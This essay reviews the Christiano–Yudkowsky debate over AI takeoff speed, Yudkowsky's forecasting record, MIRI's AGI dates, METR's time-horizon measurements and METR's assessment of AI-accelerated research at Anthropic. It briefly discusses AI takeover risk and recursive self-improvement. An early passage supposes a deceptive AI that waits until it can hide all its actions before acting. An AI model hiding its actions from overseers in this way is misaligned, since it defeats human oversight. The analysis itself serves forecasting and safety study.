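Christiano mainly argued that AI's usefulness should grow gradually, because people build AI to be useful. If one system could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, a system built years earlier could have done it in a month, and so would have reached superintelligence first. He accepted that progress can jump when a large laboratory enters a field that individual programmers had worked on, as DeepMind did with Go, but he did not expect such jumps in an industry that had already invested trillions of dollars.

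Yudkowsky replied that a small step can cross a threshold. If each neutron in a nuclear chain reaction produces 1.001 new ones on average, one neutron has about 22,000 descendants in the ten-thousandth generation. If the average is 0.999, the chain has almost certainly died out by then. He thought AI that improves itself could behave the same way. He also gave the example of deception, where an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has a reason to wait, but one that can hide everything has a reason to act.

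Yudkowsky's favourite example was human evolution. He said that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain machinery of humans but far less than 10% of the impact. Christiano answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas engineers will try to make AI useful at every stage. That explains why the jump in impact was so large, but Yudkowsky could still say the jump proves that some small change in design generalises very widely. Neither argument shows whether AI developers will find such a change before or after AI has transformed the economy.

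Yudkowsky also expected regulation to keep the effects of earlier AI systems from showing up in the growth figures. He said that people could already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the delay was bureaucratic. He thought the company that ends the world might already have the technology for a true self-driving car, but that regulators would normally have taken a few more years to approve it.

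### Three suggestions and a counter-offer

This belief ruled out most of the obvious bets. Christiano expected sudden leaps in ability to show up as sudden leaps in revenue, but Yudkowsky expected rules and habits to block the revenue. Christiano guessed that Codex, OpenAI's code-writing system, would quickly reach some value below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky thought he might be talked into betting on "literally anything else but that", but neither man would have been surprised if Codex stagnated.

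Economic growth was a more promising subject for a bet. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before doom. Yudkowsky said that such a year, if AI had clearly caused it, would seem much closer to Christiano's picture than to his own, although his model didn't rule it out. But Yudkowsky could win a bet on this only if the world ended before such a year occurred.

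In February 2022, commenting on the Olympiad terms, Yudkowsky listed three predictions that he thought likelier if Christiano was right:

- average programmers of a certain level (he named one, Mike Blume) earning $10 million a year;
- the world economy doubling in any four-year period before the world ends;
- somebody spending $10 trillion on training a single AI model.

The first suggestion would make sense if AI made programmers hugely productive while companies still needed them, but Christiano did not expect many programmers ever to earn that much. He did not expect a $10 trillion training run until after humanity had faced the risk from misaligned AI, and he assumed Yudkowsky agreed that society would eventually spend more than that. So only the second suggestion reflected a real disagreement.

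Christiano offered to bet on a weaker version of it, four years of growth above 10% a year by 2045. Four such years would raise world output by at least 46%, well short of doubling. Yudkowsky would win as soon as it became clear that there was no time left for four such years, for example if output grew by less than 10% one year and 50% the next. Christiano found this unsatisfying, because Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end. A later deadline would have raised Christiano's probability of fast growth and made it even harder for Yudkowsky to win.

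They also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could make a surprising prediction. According to Christiano, they found no "clean disagreements that would resolve before the end of days". Christiano accepted that they might agree about the next five years, as Yudkowsky suspected, but said that if so, Yudkowsky should not later claim those years had proved him right.

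### Spending, revenue and the trend line

World output was growing far more slowly than 10% a year in late 2026, so the growth question was still unsettled. Measurable trends looked more like Christiano's picture. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose from 150 in August 2025 to 167 in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI calculates for the period since September 2024. This steady trend is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky, since he expected trends to stay steady until shortly before the end.

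Spending distinguishes the two views a little better. In 2021 Christiano thought the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and development, and he expected this to reach trillions before the end. Yudkowsky called that scenario "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before. This figure covers more than AI, and most of it is not for research, but it is a large move towards Christiano's scenario. Spending has risen steeply, but not as fast as the leap that Christiano said would bring him closer to Yudkowsky's view, in which total research spending would go from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

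AI revenue grew much faster than Christiano's guess about Codex implied. A business that earned $10 million in 2021 and doubled every year would have earned $320 million in 2026. Anthropic, an AI company whose Claude models write a great deal of code, had annualised revenue above $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to a source cited by Reuters, though only part of that comes from coding. Christiano was right, however, that AI would start earning large sums well before any catastrophe.

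### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

In Christiano's picture of takeoff, AI would at some point double the speed of the whole field of AI research. The next doubling might take six months, the one after that three months, and so on. Those intervals add up to a year (6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months), so even his gradual takeoff would be very fast at the end.

AI companies have begun to report on this themselves. Using ratings made by its own models, Anthropic calculated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. In November, OpenAI gave a model its first "High" rating for self-improvement, according to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026).

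A model can do much of the work without making progress much faster, so the speed of progress is a better test. Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, and the increase must be plausibly due to AI. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached that point. It invited METR, a non-profit that assesses AI risk, to check.

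METR spent eleven weeks examining confidential data and interviewing staff, and published its findings on 5 November. Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

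Rodriguez explained in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% from the public version, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the part that matters most to takeoff.

That week Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought the company already had. Cotra, who wrote *Biological Anchors*, is a colleague of the METR researchers but did not work on their report. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, argued that the research itself must have sped up by far more than a factor of two, because AI speeds up research without directly supplying more chips or data, and each new idea is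 harder to find than the last.

None of this shows that the acceleration will feed itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives a threshold for that, similar to the one for Yudkowsky's neutrons. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further improvements to the algorithms. With the number of researchers and the amount of computation fixed, progress keeps accelerating if a 1% gain in the efficiency of algorithms raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1%, and growth slows down if it raises the rate by less than 1%.

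They roughly calculate that AI crosses the threshold if each extra point on Epoch AI's index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggested a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, and the figure had been rising. This is compatible with METR's later finding, because a company can move twice as fast as it used to while still depending on a growing supply of people and chips.

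The loop could also speed up briefly and then stall. Suppose two processes each use half of the computation in training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminates the computation used by that process, training becomes only twice as efficient. METR found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the coming year, but its report covers one company and mostly tasks that are easy to measure.

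### Which man's picture this resembles

In 2021 Christiano said that AI would automate AI research gradually, before the end of the world. Yudkowsky said that AI doing all of the research sounded like something that would happen only after the end, though he didn't want to be definite. AI now does a substantial part of the research at one leading company, and the world has not ended. That favours Christiano on the order of events, but the full automation that Yudkowsky doubted would come before the end has not happened.

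The economic test could still favour Yudkowsky. Cotra writes in her subtitle that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". That would leave no time for four years of rapid growth in the world economy, and Yudkowsky would have been right that no such boom comes first. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar possibility, in which AI becomes much better at optimising algorithms without becoming much better at the broader work that drives the economy. Christiano acknowledged in 2021 that an early takeoff would undermine his forecast, because he had assumed that companies would first have time to invest enormous sums.

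By November 2026 he described the chance of an AI takeover within a year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", according to Way Into AI. Even if he was right that takeoff would be gradual, one that began this early would give alignment researchers less time than he had hoped.

### Yudkowsky's forecasting record

Christiano complained in the 2021 chat that Yudkowsky kept describing people as "caught flat-footed" by events he had not predicted himself. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, a May 2022 essay by the LessWrong user Jotto999, made this a general criticism. Jotto999 compared Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who always says that a recession may be coming, never says when, and takes credit whenever the market falls. He or she argued that a real record needs enough forecasts to rule out luck, registered in advance with probabilities and in terms clear enough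 that people agree on the result. Jotto999 did give Yudkowsky credit for his bets with Caplan and Christiano.

Two tweets by Yudkowsky were the immediate provocation. In April 2022, forecasters on Metaculus moved their date for a weak form of AGI earlier by about five years. Yudkowsky mocked people who update slowly in "excruciatingly predictable directions" and wondered what a forecast of their own forecast three years later would look like. When the date moved much earlier again in May, he mocked them again.

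Yudkowsky replied that he should get credit because his first tweet had implicitly predicted the second move. Eli Tyre answered that if the date had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question, and everybody would have forgotten the tweet. Another commenter, artifex, argued that the estimate was so volatile that a five-year move at some point in three years was nearly certain anyway. The date on the site's question about general AI moved from June 2036 in July 2022 to July 2043 two months later, then back to March 2038, so predicting a move that large in either direction took little skill.

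The forecasters may not have been as slow as Yudkowsky thought, either. One of them, David Johnston, had doubted that anybody would bother to build a single system that could handle language and play games, as the question required. Then DeepMind announced Gato, which did both, and he moved his date from 2034 to 2026. Much of that change was about the terms of the question rather than the general pace of AI.

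Daniel Kokotajlo, who also forecasts AI, thought the essay's original wording was unfair because Yudkowsky had never literally claimed a great forecasting record. Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied". Kokotajlo agreed that Yudkowsky barely had a record, but thought his views on AGI were better than those of the typical Metaculus forecaster, who in Kokotajlo's view should have updated before Gato. Another defence was that Yudkowsky gave no dates because he thought nobody had enough information to give any. Jotto999 replied that a very uncertain forecaster can give a very wide distribution.

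Yudkowsky had also claimed that he did better than the economist Robin Hanson in a debate about AI that began in 2008. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Hanson expected AI to change the world gradually, over decades or centuries. Hanson had predicted that AI would learn to use CYC, a hand-built database of common knowledge, well before it could learn from ordinary human writing. Language models learned from ordinary writing first. Christiano agreed that Yudkowsky's views had held up better than Hanson's overall, but not on takeoff. Yudkowsky had imagined a very small group building an AI that quickly took over the world, but by 2022 the leading projects cost billions of dollars.

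The LessWrong user habryka objected that teams of about ten people still produced some of the best AI. Ten months later somebody counted almost 300 names on the list of contributors to GPT-4, and habryka accepted this as evidence for Christiano. But people could argue for years about who won the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky because neither had attached probabilities to most of what they said, which was the essay's complaint.

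Readers who looked for forecasts by Yudkowsky that could be scored found only a few. He bought shares on 23 March 2020, the day the market reached its low for the year. A public registry listed two bets he had lost and none he had won. One was at even odds, and in the other he had staked 1 to win 20, so losing it is weak evidence about his judgement. The Olympiad bet later added one success, on an event he had given a 16% probability. So few results can't show whether events he calls 16% likely happen about 16% of the time.

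That June, Ben Garfinkel reviewed Yudkowsky's record more broadly in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He had read old papers, blog posts and mailing lists, and came away thinking that the record was worse than he had realised. A defender of Yudkowsky pointed out that Jotto999 shared this criticism approvingly, although it relied on the same sort of informal statements that Jotto999 had refused to count in Yudkowsky's favour, and that almost nobody in the field met Jotto999's standard. Both complaints are fair. If informal statements count for neither side, Yudkowsky and most people who disagree with him have to base their confidence about takeoff on their arguments.

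## AI progress up to late 2026 compared with MIRI's dates

Yudkowsky has few scored forecasts, but most of his and his colleagues' statements about dates imply a year when they can be checked. The table gives the year for each statement. None had clearly failed by early December 2026.

| Statement | Years to watch | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2017: a medium-to-high probability of no AGI by 2035 | Up to 2035 | AGI before then |
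| Soares, 2021: perhaps ten or twenty years, possibly two | 2023 to 2041 | No AGI until long after 2041 |
| Yudkowsky, December 2021: a median well before 2050 | Up to the 2040s | No AGI by 2050 |
| Yudkowsky, December 2022: a fair chance of living to see kindergarten | Autumn 2028 or 2029 | Very little |
| MIRI staff poll, autumn 2023: a median of 9 years and a mean of 14.6 | 2032 and 2038 | AGI many years before or after |
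| Yudkowsky, December 2023: the last employable people were born in 2016 or 2020 | 2034 to 2038 | Many people born after 2020 starting intellectual careers |
| MIRI, January 2024: AGI no longer likely to take thirty years or more | Up to 2054 | No AGI by then |
| Yudkowsky, February 2024: more like five years than 50, but perhaps two or ten | 2026 to 2034 | Ordinary life continuing long after 2034 |

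Only the earliest dates in these forecasts have passed. Soares's two-year mark passed in late 2023 and Yudkowsky's in February 2026. Both men had offered two years only as a possibility, so the passing of those dates is weak evidence against their forecasts.

The kindergarten window runs to 2029 because many American schools admit only children who are five by about the start of September, and a child conceived in December 2022 might turn five slightly too late to start in 2028. If schools open as usual in both years, that will count very little against Yudkowsky's forecast, since he gave those children a fair chance of reaching kindergarten.

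The staff poll is a better test. A majority of the researchers predicted AGI in under ten years, which means before late 2033. If it comes in 2045, most of them will have been wrong by more than a decade. But if AGI arrives in 2028, someone who answered nine years will have guessed about four years too late. That error would leave alignment researchers with even less time than MIRI expected, which would make the 2022 verdict look stronger.

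### From four minutes to a working week

The most widely cited measure of AI progress since the poll is METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. Task length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task, fits a curve that predicts success from the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The time horizon measures how difficult a task the AI can do, not how long it can work. AI agents usually finish several times faster than people.

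The first five figures below come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The last comes from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which relays a report in The Information.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
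| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Added by METR in May 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

When MIRI polled its staff, the best AI time horizon was around four minutes. In the three and a half years after GPT-4, it grew to a working week. If that week is 40 hours, the horizon grew 600-fold, or one doubling every four and a half months. Faisal gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months for recent models.

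Extending this line to a date for AGI requires an assumption about how long a horizon AGI needs. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, guessed that AI would begin seriously improving itself at a horizon between a few weeks and a few months. If the horizon starts at 40 hours in September 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach three working weeks in about March 2027 and three working months in about October 2027. Both dates are roughly five years before the median in MIRI's poll. But Alexander warned that the horizon needed in real life might correspond to a completely different number on METR's chart.

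### Where METR's tasks ran out

METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it can do, and by early 2026 it was running short of tasks that models failed. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the collection. METR's confidence interval for that model ran from 5 to 66 hours, a 13-fold range. At one doubling every four months, that range spans fifteen months of progress. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration around that time was real or a statistical artefact.

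METR revised the series twice in early 2026. In January METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals. In March METR (2026) reported a mistake in its curve fitting. Correcting it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less. A 20% cut equals only about five or six weeks of progress, so it hardly changes the trend, but it shows that the results depended more on METR's statistical choices as the tasks became too easy. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so the figure for Claude Mythos Preview is only a lower bound.

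METR responded on 20 November with a harder collection of tasks, introduced in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It includes much longer tasks, so the working-week figure for GPT-6 Astra does not have to rely on the old collection. However, METR partly estimated how long people would need for the new tasks.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin thinks the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers, and better tasks of the same kind would not change that view. METR's original tasks had answers that a computer could score, and none involved dealing with other agents. Few required using a scarce resource sparingly, and few penalized a single mistake. Witkin also thinks the people METR timed were a very small and biased sample of its own peers.

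METR acknowledges much of this. The professionals it times start each task without context, like a new hire, and probably take longer than someone who already knows the code. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean that AI can do a day of an experienced employee's work. METR has also found that the agents it tests do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it.

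These objections cast more doubt on how long the chart's horizons are than on how fast they grow. If every horizon is ten times too long, the doubling time stays the same and AI reaches any given level about a year later than the chart suggests, which matters little to a forecast of 2032. The objections would matter much more if the gap between tidy tasks and real work were growing.

### Real research tasks at OpenAI

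In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared METR's chart and the AI Futures Project's forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He found that AI could complete only much shorter tasks in real research than the extrapolations implied, and he argues that the gap is growing. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that OpenAI's AI could complete at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than the extrapolations predicted.

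OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives enough figures for a rough check. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. A curve like METR's, drawn through the two figures for each month, gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
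|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 15 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes | Over 18 months |

Each curve has only two points, and the 80% values are far below the shortest tasks in the data, so the curves show only the direction of change. But they suggest that METR's chart and Naam's criticism can both be right, because AI is getting better at long tasks at close to the pace METR measured, while the length of task it can do reliably has barely changed.

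The time horizon for real work at OpenAI is also much shorter than the one on METR's chart. It is two and a quarter hours, about one-eighteenth of a working week, which puts it about fifteen months behind the chart at the chart's rate of growth.

The success rate an agent needs depends on how easily people can spot its failures. If a computer can test the answer, an agent that succeeds half the time is very useful because it can try again. That rate is too low when a failure takes weeks to notice, as it may when a researcher chooses the wrong direction. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

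METR's November collection included a few tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI. METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said the result did not surprise him. Two kinds of task are a small sample, and neither has a long enough history to show a trend. But designing tests is part of the research AI would have to do to improve itself without people.

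This weakness matters for both T and A, the time that alignment research needs. A computer can't easily check whether a system pursues what its makers intend. If AI improves fastest at work that a computer can score, it may speed up the arrival of AGI more than it speeds up alignment research.

### Why nobody could declare AGI reached

In late 2026, AI systems did things that would have seemed extraordinary in 2022. Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, a weekly blog post from late November, reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and that Anthropic had since used Claude to shorten the proof in Lean from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A computer can check a Lean proof of any length, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement is the one mathematicians care about. A blog post is also weak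 evidence for such a large claim. Even if the proof is correct, it comes from mathematics, the clearest example of work whose results a computer can check.

Scores rose just as steeply on a test designed to be hard to prepare for. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts an AI in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The best AI score at its release in March 2026 was about half a percent. In September the foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with its standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model remembers. The first score is the fairer comparison with other models, and the gap between the two shows how much a result can depend on the software around a model.

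Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation called Astra "a meaningful step change" on OpenAI's launch page, but the foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Failing to learn games that anybody can learn is good evidence that a system lacks general intelligence, but learning them does not show that it can run a laboratory or a company for a year.

Later models did not settle the matter. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by early December. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz judged it more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways, and he kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most of his work.

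The larger obstacle is that forecasters resolve AGI questions by different methods. Metaculus uses a checklist of tests. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good forecasting records, asks whether most of its panel will agree that AGI exists. The AI Futures Project asks whether a company would rather give up its people or its AI. A system could pass the checklist while most experts deny that it is AGI, or replace a company's researchers but fail the physical task on the checklist.

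### Forecasts made in 2026

The AI Futures Project gave the earliest dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and so able to automate all white-collar work.

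The group has changed its dates several times. Its *AI 2027* scenario, from April 2025, described an AI that automates its own development in 2027. That December the group moved its date for superintelligence to 2034, as The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported, and Kokotajlo gave his own date as around 2030. In August 2026 he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. In November Eli Lifland moved his median for the same event from about 2030 to 2027.

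METR's report on Anthropic was the main reason for the November change. Taking METR's 1.9-fold acceleration and its 80% share for AI, Lifland and colleagues credited AI with a speed-up of 1.7 times, since

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The group mostly concluded that the model had been too cautious, rather than that the estimate was too high. When they kept only the model's scenarios that matched METR's estimate, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher moved to February 2027. Also requiring a plausible speed-up for the previous May made that date later.

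This calculation depends heavily on METR's uncertain number. At 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range, it gives an AI speed-up of only 1.24 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also warned that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Some of the group's simpler methods do not need METR's number. One extends Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does and gives late 2027. Another extends employees' estimates of how much AI helps them and gives mid-2028. Both still depend on self-reports from the companies and their staff.

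Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but thought some people were overreacting. He thought the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was somewhat below 50%, and he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thought people should have revised their dates months sooner, because the companies had already been describing the acceleration. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), most people in the AI safety community still considered the most extreme risks a few years away rather than a few months.

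The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave much later dates. It answered in April and May 2026, before METR's report. Its definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| Forecast | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
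| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat below 50% in 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A "weakly general" AI | Median of August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The first general AI system | Median of October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than professionals at the 90th percentile | Median of 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | Median of 2050, if before 2100 |

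The expert panel's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel's median probability that most of its members would agree AGI had arrived by then was 80%. Multiplying this by the 50% chance implied by a median date gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so without the assumption the experts' median date would be later than 2050.

Different definitions explain some of the spread, but not the gap between the earliest and latest dates. Outperforming the top experts at virtually everything is harder than outperforming a professional at the 90th percentile. Yet Lifland and colleagues gave the harder one about an even chance before 2028, more than twenty years before the expert panel's date for the easier one. MIRI's median of 2032 is much closer to the AI Futures Project's dates than to the panel's.

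Mowshowitz also separated several events that people call a "timeline", including the arrival of an AI with some ability, the moment when people can no longer change the outcome, a visible takeover and everybody's death. MIRI's poll was about an ability, while Yudkowsky's remarks about kindergarten and the lost tooth were about death. If AGI arrives in 2028 and the children of 2022 start school that autumn, the poll's median will have been too late and the kindergarten remark will still be unresolved.

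### Metaculus from 2022 to 2026

Forecasts on Metaculus's two main AGI questions shifted a great deal in 2022. The predicted date for weakly general AI became much earlier that spring, while the date for the first general AI system moved both earlier and later over the following months.

| When forecasters answered | Median for the first general AI system | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | June 2036 | 14 |
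| September 2022 | July 2043 | 21 |
| Later | March 2038 | About 15 |
| July 2026 | October 2032 | 6 |

Between July 2022 and July 2026, the median date moved less than four years earlier. The time left until that date fell from fourteen years to six, mostly because four years had passed. The forecasts made in July 2022, before ChatGPT, were therefore not drastically different from those made after four more years of progress. Someone who used only the September 2022 median for comparison, however, would think the crowd had brought its date forward by more than a decade.

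In July 2026, the median forecast on the weaker question was August 2028, based on about 1,800 forecasters. That is two years later than the date forecaster David Johnston chose after DeepMind announced Gato. The question requires one system to pass a short Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on school mathematics and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Separate systems could do most of these tasks years earlier, so the date depends partly on whether anybody wants to combine the tests.

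The terms for the first general AI system are harder to meet. A single system has to pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, solve interview-level programming problems and answer at least 75% of the questions correctly in every MMLU subject. The last condition has the same flaw as Barnett and Besiroglu's: so many of the official virology answers are wrong that even an AI with perfect knowledge would score below 75%. Unless Metaculus overlooks the faulty questions, AGI could arrive without resolving the forecast.

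This matters for MIRI because its poll used a Metaculus definition. The footnote reporting the poll refers only to "this Metaculus market", without saying which of the two it was. It was probably the harder question, because one researcher answered 52 years. It is hard to believe that anyone at MIRI in late 2023 expected AI to need until 2075 to do school mathematics and play an Atari game, but someone might have expected a robot that can assemble a model car to take that long.

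In 2023, MIRI's median researcher gave a date of autumn 2032. If MIRI used the harder question, Metaculus forecasters had reached almost exactly the same date by July 2026. If it used the easier one, their date was four years earlier than MIRI's.
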